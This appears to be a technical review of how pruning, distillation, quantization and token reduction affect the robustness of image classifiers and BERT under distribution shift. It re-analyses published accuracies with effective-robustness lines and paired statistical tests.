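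ρ(f′) − ρ(f) = [acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)] − [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

The first bracket is the measured change in accuracy under distribution shift, and the second is the change the line predicts. The line's intercept cancels on the probit scale, so the result depends on the line only through its slope.

The fit has to exclude the compressed models, just as Taori and colleagues excluded models with robustness interventions from theirs. Otherwise a method that lowers accuracy under shift would also lower the line used to judge it.

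The other test compares the compressed model with a smaller uncompressed model that has the same clean accuracy. It works even where the relation is curved. The smaller model can be hard to find, because most families of networks come in only a few sizes, and a model from another family may have a different training recipe, which can affect robustness more than compression does. Researchers could train narrower versions of the original or use checkpoints from early in its training, but early checkpoints are a fair match only on shifts where partly trained networks are known to follow the relation.

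*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares large networks after compression with smaller networks of similar size. This comparison is useful when a device has a fixed amount of memory. But two networks of the same size can differ in clean accuracy, and the line would then also predict different accuracy under shift.

### Measures that leave out the line

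The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original to the compressed model. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) uses it for networks with 4-bit weights, and calls the loss under shift a robustness gap because clean accuracy hardly changes. The clean accuracy of one network, the vision transformer DeiT-S, falls from 79.85% to 78.94%, which the paper describes as negligible. But for a model with about 39% accuracy under corruption, a clean loss of 0.91 points predicts a loss under corruption of 1.2 points if the line's probit slope is 1, and 2.8 points if the slope is 2.3.

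In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measure a network's excess error, which is its error on shifted data minus its error on clean data. They write that pruning would ideally leave this unchanged. That assumes the line relating shifted accuracy to clean accuracy has a slope of 1 when both are in plain percentages. If the slope is m and pruning lowers clean accuracy by c points, a pruned network that stays exactly on the line has (m − 1)c points more excess error than the original. With the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69, a 2-point loss of clean accuracy adds 1.4 points of excess error even though the relation still holds.

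The relative drop is the accuracy lost between clean and shifted data, divided by clean accuracy. It has the same problem, since less accurate models lose a larger share of their accuracy even when they lie on the ImageNet-V2 line.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) divide a pruned network's accuracy on each corruption by the unpruned network's accuracy on the same corruption. This ratio accounts for the difficulty of the corruption but not for the loss of clean accuracy. Removing 90% of their ResNet-50's weights lowers its clean accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%, a ratio of 0.947. For two ordinary models with those clean accuracies, the ImageNet-V2 line predicts a ratio of 0.930 on ImageNet-V2. We would therefore expect the ratio under shift to be somewhat lower than the clean ratio even if pruning only lowered clean accuracy.

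Measuring the loss in points or as a ratio can also change which shift appears more damaging. In the experiments of Cha and colleagues, token reduction lowers the accuracy of DeiT-S from 54.22% to 51.43% in simulated fog and from 33.89% to 31.62% under Gaussian noise. The loss in points is larger in fog (2.79 against 2.27), but the ratio of reduced to original accuracy is lower under noise (0.933 against 0.949).

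Liebenwein and colleagues also measure a network's prune potential on a dataset, which is the largest share of its weights that pruning can remove before its error there rises by more than a set margin, 0.5 points in their experiments. This is useful to a team that wants to know how much compression a particular use will tolerate. However, if the line is steep, prune potential falls under shift even when the pruned network stays on the line. To keep the shifted loss within 0.5 points, the clean loss has to stay within 0.5/m, where m is the line's slope. On the CIFAR-10 line, that is 0.3 points, which is hard to measure because it equals the standard error of a 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

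Effective robustness is the only one of these measures that accounts for the slope, but its result is unreliable if the line is inaccurate.

### A worked example with DeiT-S

The following calculation is original to this report. It uses DeiT-S with ToMe removing 8 tokens at every layer, tested on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and averaged over 15 corruptions. The accuracies come from Cha and colleagues, except for the uncompressed model's clean accuracy, which they don't report. For that, the calculation uses the 79.85% reported by Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues. Probit values are in brackets.

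| Test set | Uncompressed | 8 tokens removed per layer | Change in points | Change on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% (0.836) | 79.40% (0.820) | −0.45 | −0.016 |
| Severity 5 | 39.40% (−0.269) | 37.99% (−0.306) | −1.41 | −0.037 |

Accuracy drops about three times as much under corruption as on clean data when measured in percentage points, and 2.3 times as much on the probit scale. The two ratios differ partly because the same probit step covers more percentage points near 40% than near 80%.

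If the reference line has a probit slope of 1, accuracy under corruption should fall by the same 0.016 probits as clean accuracy, from −0.269 to −0.285, or 38.8%. The measured accuracy is 37.99%, 0.8 points lower, so token reduction would have broken the relation. If the slope is 2.3, the line predicts the full drop to 37.99%, and the relation would hold.

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
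| Drop in points | 0.45 clean, 1.41 shifted | Worse under shift |
| Change in excess error | +0.96 points | Worse under shift |
| Relative drop from clean to shifted | 50.7% before, 52.2% after | Slightly worse |
| Ratio to the uncompressed model | 0.994 clean, 0.964 shifted | Worse under shift |
| Largest tested removal rate within 0.5 points | At least 8 clean, 2 shifted | Much worse under shift |
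| Change in effective robustness, slope 1 | −0.8 points | Break |
| Change in effective robustness, slope 2.3 | 0 | No break |

The obvious way to estimate the slope is to add DeiT-B, the larger uncompressed model of the same family. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues give its clean accuracy as 81.98%. Cha and colleagues list no uncompressed score for it under corruption, but they do report 46.50% for DeiT-B with light token removal concentrated in the later layers. The same treatment leaves DeiT-S only 0.03 points below its uncompressed score, so 46.50% is probably close to the missing figure. The slope between the two models is then

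(−0.088 + 0.269) / (0.915 − 0.836) ≈ 2.3

and the shortfall disappears. If uncompressed DeiT-B in fact scores a little higher, the line is a little steeper.

A second pair of models gives a similar result. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (2022) tests distilled versions of DeiT-S and DeiT-B. At severity 5, DeiT-S has 81.0% clean and 40.1% shifted accuracy, and DeiT-B has 83.2% and 47.1%. The slope is about 2.1, which leaves a shortfall of only 0.1 points.

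This is weak evidence that token reduction kept DeiT-S on the line. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how far ordinary models scatter around it. If DeiT-B had scored two points lower under corruption, which would be unremarkable for a single network, the slope would be 1.7 and the shortfall 0.4 points.

DeiT-B is also on the wrong side. Token reduction made DeiT-S less accurate, so the relevant part of the line lies below DeiT-S, towards the smaller DeiT-T. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) lists all three uncompressed models, with accuracy on ImageNet-C as a whole instead of at severity 5 alone:

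| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C | Probit slope to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.1% | 44.23% | 1.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 57.20% | 1.7 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 62.06% | |

A slope of 1.3 leaves a shortfall of 0.6 points at severity 5. But a slope measured over all severities may not hold at the highest one, and comparing DeiT-S with DeiT-B suggests that the line gets steeper as corruption gets worse. Averaged over all five severities, the token-reduced DeiT-S scores 56.39%, compared with the 57.20% in the table. That is a fall of 0.021 on the probit scale, or 1.3 times the clean fall, so there is no shortfall on this comparison.

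Combining results from different papers like this is risky because differences in image preparation could easily outweigh the loss in question. Cha and colleagues measure 33.79% for uncompressed DeiT-S under shot noise at severity 5, while Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues measure 30.36% for what appears to be the same model. The published figures are consistent with either no break or a break of about half a point.

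### Sampling error and paired tests

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this is 0.18 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of that size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 0.25 points, so a loss of 0.45 points in clean accuracy could be chance.

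Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let n be the number of images, b the number that only the original classifies correctly, and c the number that only the compressed model does. The loss in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. McNemar's test, which Cha and colleagues use to compare ways of removing tokens on natural shifts, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.

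The counts for DeiT-S show how much pairing helps. The uncompressed model is right on 295,479 of 750,000 corrupted images, and the token-reduced model gets 25,017 of those wrong. The net loss is about 10,600, so the reduced model must get about 14,400 images right that the original got wrong. If all the images were independent, the paired standard error would be 0.03 points, compared with 0.08 for separate test sets.

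The images aren't independent because they are 15 corrupted versions of the same 50,000 photographs. In the worst case, where every version of a photograph gives the same result, the paired standard error rises to 0.10 points. A loss of 1.41 points is still far too large to be due to chance.

The clean loss is less certain than the corrupted loss, relative to its size. If token reduction changed the correctness of 5% of clean images, about the same share as under corruption, the standard error of the clean loss would also be 0.10 points. A clean loss of 0.35 points instead of 0.45 would raise the slope needed to explain the corrupted loss from 2.3 to 3.0, and a clean loss of 0.55 would lower it to 1.9. The true share is probably smaller on clean images, but robustness studies still need precise clean scores because a small error in the clean loss can noticeably change the slope.

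A paired test on shifted images can show only that accuracy fell. To show that a model moved off the line, a study also needs to account for uncertainty in the line itself. Taori and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by refitting the line to 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the data). A study of compression could resample images in the same way, keeping all versions of a photograph together, and recompute the change in effective robustness each time. It would also have to resample the reference models, since different models could change the slope.

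Retraining adds another source of variation. Hooker and colleagues train 30 networks for each level of pruning so that one unusual run barely affects the average. ToMe doesn't change the weights, so measuring its effect on one network requires no repeated training, but a claim about vision transformers in general would require testing several separately trained networks.

### What a study has to report

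To settle whether an efficiency method breaks the relation, a study has to report at least:

- clean and shifted accuracy for both the original and the compressed model, to two decimal places, with the same images and preprocessing, and separately for each severity and compression rate;
- the same scores for several uncompressed models with the same training data and a similar recipe, some less accurate than the compressed model and some more;
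- the slope of the line through those uncompressed models, the scale used for the fit, and the typical distance of a model from the line;
- the change in effective robustness from the original to the compressed model, with an interval that covers uncertainty in both the line and the test images;
- the number of separately trained networks behind each result, if the method involves training.

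## Pruning and distillation: does compression cost extra robustness?

Pruning can reduce accuracy under shift more than expected from clean accuracy. The size of the extra loss depends on the pruning method, the network and the shift. On CIFAR-10, some methods remove 95% of a network's weights without lowering its average accuracy under corruption. On ImageNet, a common method lowers accuracy on noisy images far more than expected. Distilled networks usually do worse under shift than their teachers, but about as well as ordinary networks of the same size.

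Four groups report that compressed models are less robust to shifts than the originals, and a fifth reports that compression can make a network more robust. Much of this disagreement shrinks in comparisons between models of equal clean accuracy.

### The images that pruning affects most

Hooker and colleagues asked which images account for the small loss of clean accuracy after pruning. They pruned by gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and recorded the most common answer to each test image at that level. They marked an image as affected by pruning if the most common answer from the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned networks. The procedure doesn't use the true label.

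Pruning 90% of the weights changed the usual answer for 10.3% of ImageNet test images but lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points. Many of these answers were wrong before pruning, since an unpruned network classifies only 39.8% of the affected images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy also falls on images that are poor tests because their correct label is debatable. In a study with 85 volunteers, the given label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of affected images and 9% of the others. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% versus 40%) and to require a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% versus 9%).

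These images are all clean, so they don't show what happens under shift. Hooker and colleagues tested that with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. They report losses relative to the unpruned network, which don't account for the reference line. The last column of the table uses their accuracies to compare the losses on the probit scale. A value of 1 means that accuracy fell by as many probits on corrupted images as on clean ones.

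| Test images | Unpruned | 70% removed | 90% removed | Relative loss at 90% | Probit fall at 90%, as a multiple of the clean fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 5.3% | 1 |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| Contrast | 42.30% | 41.34% | 38.04% | 10.1% | 0.9 |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 14.5% | 1.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 27.6% | 2.6 |
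| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 29.7% | 2.7 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 40.1% | 3.7 |

On the probit scale, the multiple is between 0.8 and 1.2 for nine of the twelve corruptions with published accuracies, which is about what a reference line with a slope of 1 would predict. The exceptions are the three kinds of noise. The relative losses, by contrast, make pruning look harmful under every corruption.

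The noise results probably reflect a break, though the study did not test smaller unpruned networks, which could confirm it. The uncompressed DeiT models discussed earlier had probit slopes of 1.3 to 1.7 over ImageNet-C as a whole. A slope of 1.7 predicts 34.0% accuracy under impulse noise for the heavily pruned network, but measured accuracy was 8.7 points lower. The gap would be smaller if the slope for noise alone were steeper.

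One possible reason is that pruned networks rely more on fine detail, which noise hides more easily than broad patterns. Miller and colleagues' theory of noise allows for this, but none of these studies tested it on pruned networks.

On ImageNet-A, accuracy falls steadily as pruning increases, from 0.89% to 0.36% at 90% pruning. This 60% relative loss makes the drop seem larger than it is, because the number of correct answers falls only from about 67 to 27 out of 7,500. ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50s misclassified, and these networks are ResNet-50s, so they had almost no accuracy to lose.

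### The prune-retrain loop

Liebenwein and colleagues used a slower method that retrains the network after each round of pruning:

1. Train a network from random weights in the usual way.
2. Rank its remaining weights by importance and set a fixed share of the least important to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights for as many epochs as in the original training, with the same learning-rate schedule.
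4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is small enough.

The simplest measure of a weight's importance is its size. Another measure also considers how strongly the weight's input responds to sample images. The same loop can remove whole filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional network), which speeds up the network on ordinary hardware more than setting scattered weights to zero does.

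They then measured each network's prune potential, the largest share of its weights that can be removed without raising error by more than 0.5 points. The table gives results for pruning by weight size. The corrupted images are at severity 3 of 5, and the last column gives the prune potential on the corruption where it is lowest.

| Network | Training data | Clean | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
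|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| WRN16-8, a wide network | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |

A potential of 0% means that even the lightest pruning tested lowered accuracy by more than half a point. ResNet20 had a potential of 0% under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. When Liebenwein and colleagues themselves added increasing amounts of random noise, its potential quickly fell to zero, at noise levels where people can still recognize the images. Noise hardly affected the wide network's potential.

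A steep reference line alone can lower prune potential, but it can't explain VGG16's result. Removing 97.9% of VGG16's weights lowers its clean error by 1.0 points, so any rising line predicts better accuracy under corruption. Yet its average prune potential under corruption is only 80.9%, so on some corruptions, pruning to 97.9% raised the error by more than half a point. Similarly, on ImageNet, removing 82% of ResNet101's weights lowers its clean error by 0.7 points, but its worst-case prune potential is zero.

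These networks meet the matched-accuracy standard and do lose extra robustness on particular corruptions. The extra loss may be small, because prune potential depends on whether the loss exceeds half a point but not on how far it exceeds it. The worst case is also the lowest of more than a dozen results, so it is sensitive to chance. Averaged over corruptions, the pruned ResNet20s had up to about 2 points more excess error than the original after weight pruning, and up to about 3 after filter pruning. In one reversal, the filter-pruning potential of DenseNet22 was higher under corruption (58.2%) than on clean images (47.4%).

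On noisy images, pruned networks matched the original network's answers more often than a separately trained copy did. This didn't guarantee that they would be as accurate as the original on every corruption.

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether the losses come from having too few weights. They repeated the experiment with some corruptions added to the training and retraining images, and measured prune potential on corruptions left out of training. VGG16's average potential on these was 97.0%, and its worst-case potential rose from zero to 96.8%. ResNet20's potential rose to 84.7% on average and 72.6% in the worst case. So a heavily pruned network can have enough capacity to handle corrupted images if its training includes them.

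However, the new corruptions were similar to those used in retraining. For example, a network retrained on impulse and shot noise was tested on Gaussian noise. Filter pruning also benefited less. When the loop removed VGG16's smallest filters, the average potential was 41.5% and the worst-case potential was still zero.

Based on these results, Liebenwein and colleagues recommend not pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur, pruning moderately if some of the shifts are known, and pruning fully only if training can account for all of them. The first recommendation makes sense when the large network can be deployed. If a device can't hold it, the alternative is a smaller unpruned network, which would usually lose accuracy under shift too. Liebenwein and colleagues didn't compare pruned networks with smaller unpruned ones.

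### Shortcuts in pruned language models

Corruptions leave the task itself unchanged. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, looked at shifts that break a shortcut. They compressed BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, and tested it on three tasks, each with a harder counterpart:

- In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share many words often do, so a model can score well by counting the overlap. HANS is a set of 30,000 artificial examples on which this shortcut fails.
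- In FEVER, the model checks a claim against evidence. The wording of a claim often gives away the answer, and a symmetric test set removes that clue.
- In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS contains pairs that are difficult to judge from their words alone.

| Weights removed | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
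| None | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 90.7% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 90.2% | 45.9% |

Removing 20% of BERT's weights slightly raises its accuracy on MNLI but lowers its accuracy on HANS by 4.3 points. Du and colleagues also removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another. In three versions of this experiment, MNLI accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, while HANS accuracy fell by 4.3 to 6.1 points. The FEVER losses are less certain, because the symmetric set has only 712 examples, which gives the measured accuracy a standard error of nearly 2 points.

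The MNLI results come close to a matched comparison because clean accuracy barely changes, but they don't show how much uncompressed models vary on HANS. Clean accuracy predicts robustness poorly when a shortcut stops working under the shift, so two uncompressed models with 84% on MNLI might also differ by several points on HANS. Each figure is an average over three runs, with no measure of their spread.

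Du and colleagues attribute the losses to a greater reliance on shortcuts. They used an existing split of the MNLI development set into examples that a shortcut solves and harder ones that it doesn't. The accuracy gap between the two grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed. This supports their explanation, although any weaker model might lose more on hard examples than on easy ones.

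### Pruning methods that preserve robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that earlier studies had chosen unsuitable pruning methods or started from networks that were too small. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, using five architectures, five pruning levels from 50% to 95%, and five training runs per combination.

Two of the methods are traditional. Fine-tuning prunes a trained network once and then trains it a little more. Gradual magnitude pruning removes weights throughout training, as Hooker and colleagues did.

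The other four come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached similar accuracy if trained alone:

- **Weight rewinding** trains the network, removes 20% of the remaining weights, resets the others to their values from early in training, and trains again. It repeats this many times.
- **Learning-rate rewinding** follows the same cycle but keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule.
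- **Edge-popup** never trains the weights. It starts with random ones and learns which to keep.
- **Biprop** does the same and also reduces each weight to one of two values, which saves more memory.

As the earlier studies had found, the traditional methods lowered accuracy under corruption, especially at high levels of pruning, but the lottery-ticket methods mostly didn't. The table gives results averaged over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C for a ResNet-18 trained without special data augmentation.

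| Method | Weights removed | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Weight rewinding | 95% | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Edge-popup | 80% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| Biprop | 80% | 93.7% | 76.1% |

With weight rewinding, the pruned network exactly matches the unpruned network's clean accuracy and is 0.6 points more accurate under corruption, so there is no sign of an extra loss of robustness.

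Learning-rate rewinding gains 1.9 points under corruption and 0.6 points on clean images. Both gains are about 0.06 on the probit scale, which is almost exactly what a reference line with a slope of 1 would predict. The pruned network is better overall, an excellent outcome for a team that needs a small model, but its effective robustness has not increased.

Edge-popup appears to raise effective robustness. With 80% of the weights removed, clean accuracy falls by 1.4 points while accuracy under corruption rises by 3.0, whereas any line with a positive slope would predict a fall in both. If the slope is 1, the pruned network is about 7 points above the line. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why compression can have this effect.

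The gain from edge-popup depends on how the network is trained. With AugMix, a method that mixes several altered versions of each training image, the unpruned ResNet-18 reaches 95.5% on clean images and 89.2% under corruption. The edge-popup network with 80% of its weights removed no longer beats it, reaching 94.3% and 87.8%. Learning-rate rewinding is still slightly better than no pruning, with 96.1% and 89.6% at 95% pruning. AugMix adds more than 15 points to the unpruned network's accuracy under corruption, about five times the largest gain from pruning in the table.

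The average over corruptions could also hide weaknesses, so Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of many frequencies to the test images. In one convolutional network with 80% of its weights removed, edge-popup and biprop reduced errors at nearly all frequencies, and the rewinding methods gave mild to moderate improvements at many of them. Traditional pruning increased errors at more frequencies than the other methods, in some cases by 10 points.

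To support their results, they prove that a sufficiently large random network very probably contains a subnetwork that closely approximates a given trained network. A close enough copy would be about as robust as the original, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be more robust. Finding the copy also requires searching in a network larger than the original.

### Repeated retraining and starting size

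Diffenderfer and colleagues tested which part of rewinding helps by starting with ordinary fine-tuning and adding the parts one at a time, again with 95% of the weights removed. A single round of pruning with longer fine-tuning gave 70.9% accuracy under corruption. Restarting the learning-rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%.

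They conclude that repeated rounds of pruning are essential, but each round also adds a nearly complete training run. Thirteen rounds take roughly 2,100 epochs, compared with 160 for the unpruned network, so part of the pruned network's advantage may come from longer training. Training an unpruned network for equally long would help separate the effect of pruning from that of longer training.

The choice of method can explain the disagreement with Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning, but not the one with Liebenwein and colleagues, whose loop also restarts the learning-rate schedule and retrains in full after every round. Diffenderfer and colleagues instead suggest starting size as the explanation, since the loop did more harm to smaller networks. This fits ResNet20, which is small, and the wide network, which pruning hardly affected. It fits VGG16 less well, which is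 large for CIFAR-10 and still had a worst-case potential of zero.

Some of the remaining conflict probably comes from how the studies measured robustness. An average over 15 corruptions can improve while accuracy on one of them falls, and Liebenwein and colleagues looked at corruptions separately. On their average measure, VGG16 could lose about 80% of its weights with little loss of performance, which is much closer to the results for rewinding. Both sets of findings are therefore consistent with careful pruning being harmless on average but harmful under a few corruptions.

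Shen and colleagues' comparison of compressed networks for small devices seems to contradict the claim that a large starting network helps. They pruned ResNets of several sizes to 11.19 million parameters, the size of a ResNet-18. They used Office-31, which contains images of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained on one of these sources and tested on the other two, and the table averages over all combinations.

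| Network with 11.19 million parameters | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 91.02% | 68.76% |
| Pruned from ResNet-34 | 89.72% | 62.65% |
| Pruned from ResNet-50 | 89.29% | 61.79% |
| Pruned from ResNet-101 | 90.90% | 51.00% |
| Pruned from ResNet-152 | 89.03% | 41.80% |
| Distilled from ResNet-34 | 93.05% | 70.25% |
| Distilled from ResNet-50 | 93.16% | 68.58% |
| Distilled from ResNet-152 | 92.37% | 69.05% |

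The network pruned from ResNet-101 and the ordinary ResNet-18 are almost equally accurate on the source they were trained on, but the pruned network is 17.8 points less accurate on the other sources. This is the largest gap at matched clean accuracy in any of these studies, and it occurs under a natural shift. The clean scores are imprecise because the SLR validation set has only about 50 images, so one image changes the score by about 2 points. Even so, the pruned network's 51.0% on the other sources is far below the uncompressed ResNets' scores, which ranged from 68.8% to 78.6%.

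The two studies compared network sizes differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues removed the same share of weights from larger and smaller networks, so the larger networks were still larger after pruning. Shen and colleagues fixed the final size, so larger networks had to lose a greater share, with ResNet-152 losing 81% and ResNet-34 losing 47%. They also removed whole filters, which Liebenwein and colleagues found riskier than removing single weights.

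Lost pre-training may also matter. The ordinary ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights, whereas Shen and colleagues describe retraining the pruned networks from scratch. If they discarded the ImageNet weights, the comparison is weak evidence about pruning itself. They probably didn't, because some pruned networks reached 98% on the SLR photographs after training on only about 450 of them. But heavy pruning could still have destroyed much of what the networks had learned from ImageNet, and a few hundred photographs from one source couldn't replace it.

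### Distilled networks and ordinary small ones

Distillation does much better than pruning in the same comparison. All three distilled networks are 1 to 2 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 on their own source, and between 0.2 points worse and 1.5 points better on the other sources. Given how much the uncompressed networks vary, these differences are too small to show that distillation changes effective robustness in either direction. The distilled networks started from ImageNet weights, which may be one reason they did better than the pruned ones.

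Du and colleagues' results for distilled language models support a similar conclusion, although they interpret the results less favourably. They tested two distilled versions of BERT, DistilBERT and MiniLM, with 66 million parameters each, and two undistilled models of the same size. One undistilled model keeps only the first six of BERT's layers, and the other is a six-layer model pre-trained from scratch.

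| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% | 52.6% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 46.4% |

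Compared with full BERT, DistilBERT loses 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 on HANS, but the undistilled small models lose nearly as much on HANS. The distilled models score higher than the undistilled ones on MNLI and slightly lower on HANS, which could mean that distillation causes a small extra loss of robustness. However, all four score so close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing that their HANS results are hard to distinguish.

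The models' clean accuracies are closer on the other two tasks. On FEVER, the distilled models and BERT cut to six layers have almost the same clean accuracy, and their scores on the symmetric set differ by less than the standard error for that set. On QQP, all four small models have practically identical clean accuracy, and DistilBERT does best on the Wikipedia pairs. A six-layer model may simply be less robust than a twelve-layer one, however it is made. This explanation fits the comparison at least as well as Du and colleagues' conclusion that the compression process itself plays a large part in the lost robustness.

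Distillation therefore looks like the safer choice for a team that can't deploy the full model. But the evidence comes from ResNets and BERT, and may not carry over to models such as CLIP, whose robustness comes largely from varied pre-training data. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces the effective robustness of broadly pre-trained networks even without compression. Retraining a pruned CLIP model on ImageNet alone, or distilling CLIP into a smaller model using only ImageNet, could have the same effect, and a comparison with ordinary ImageNet networks might not reveal it.

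## Quantization: how the effect differs between kinds of shift

Quantization keeps all of a network's weights but stores them less precisely, and two groups have reported opposite effects on robustness. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found that 4-bit weights barely change a vision transformer's clean accuracy but lower its accuracy by 4 to 6 points under some severe corruptions. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that 8-bit versions of CLIP-type models are often more robust to corruption than the originals. The groups tested different models, precisions and corruptions, and each reported only some of its results, so the findings may be compatible.

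### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer replaces a number v with the nearest point on a grid:

v̂ = s · round(clip(v/s, l, u))

Here s is the step size, and l and u are the lowest and highest levels. For weights stored in b bits, the levels usually run from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, so 4 bits give 16 levels and 8 bits give 256. With 4 bits and a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2, and a weight of 0.93 is clipped to 0.7, the highest representable value. A larger step clips fewer values but rounds the rest more coarsely.

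Weights are the same for every image, so rounding them once is enough, whereas activations, the intermediate results inside the network, change with every image. Rounding activations too lets hardware calculate with small integers, but the step size for rounding them then has to suit new images. Post-training methods typically set this step size by running a small set of clean images through the network, which is called calibration.

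Quantization-aware training rounds the numbers during training instead. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the network from learning. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if rounding left values unchanged. Some methods also learn the rounding step size. This extra training can change a network's robustness for reasons unrelated to rounding.

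### 4-bit weights under severe corruption

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues rounded weights to 4 bits with a post-training method that needs no calibration images, and left the activations at full precision. The table shows DeiT-S on ImageNet and on four ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. The fifth column compares the losses on the probit scale, and the last shows how many points a repair described below regained.

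| Test images | Full precision | 4-bit weights | Loss in points | Probit fall, as a multiple of the clean fall | Regained by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | 0.91 | 1 | |
| Contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 5.62 | 4.7 | 2.68 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 4.30 | 3.8 | 0.42 |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 4.06 | 3.8 | 0.37 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 3.90 | 3.5 | 0.27 |

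The uncompressed DeiT-S and DeiT-B gave a probit slope of about 2.3 at severity 5. That slope predicts a loss of 2.8 points under contrast changes and 2.6 under Gaussian noise, which leaves 2.8 and 1.7 points unexplained. A flatter slope would leave more unexplained, but 2.3 is an average over 15 corruptions, and the slope for contrast alone could be steeper.

These four are also the corruptions that hurt the quantized model most. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues don't report results for the other eleven, so the average loss across all fifteen could be much smaller, and could even match what the line predicts.

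Results at lower precision make it less likely that an imprecise clean score created the gap. With 3-bit weights, DeiT-S scores 73.61% on clean images, and its average over the same four corruptions falls from 34.0% to 12.1%. On the probit scale, this fall is 3.7 times the clean fall, close to the ratios at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the model is nearly useless, with 4.61% clean accuracy.

The effect also appears when the style of image changes. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and researchers train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth. For DeiT-S, 4-bit weights left accuracy on the training styles unchanged at 96.38% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 68.59% to 64.57%. A line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift would predict no loss here, whatever its slope, because clean accuracy didn't change. But the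 clean figure seems to cover all four combinations of training styles together, so the model tested on sketches may have lost a little clean accuracy. The 4.02-point loss on sketches was also the largest among 16 combinations of model and style, and the next largest was 1.36 points.

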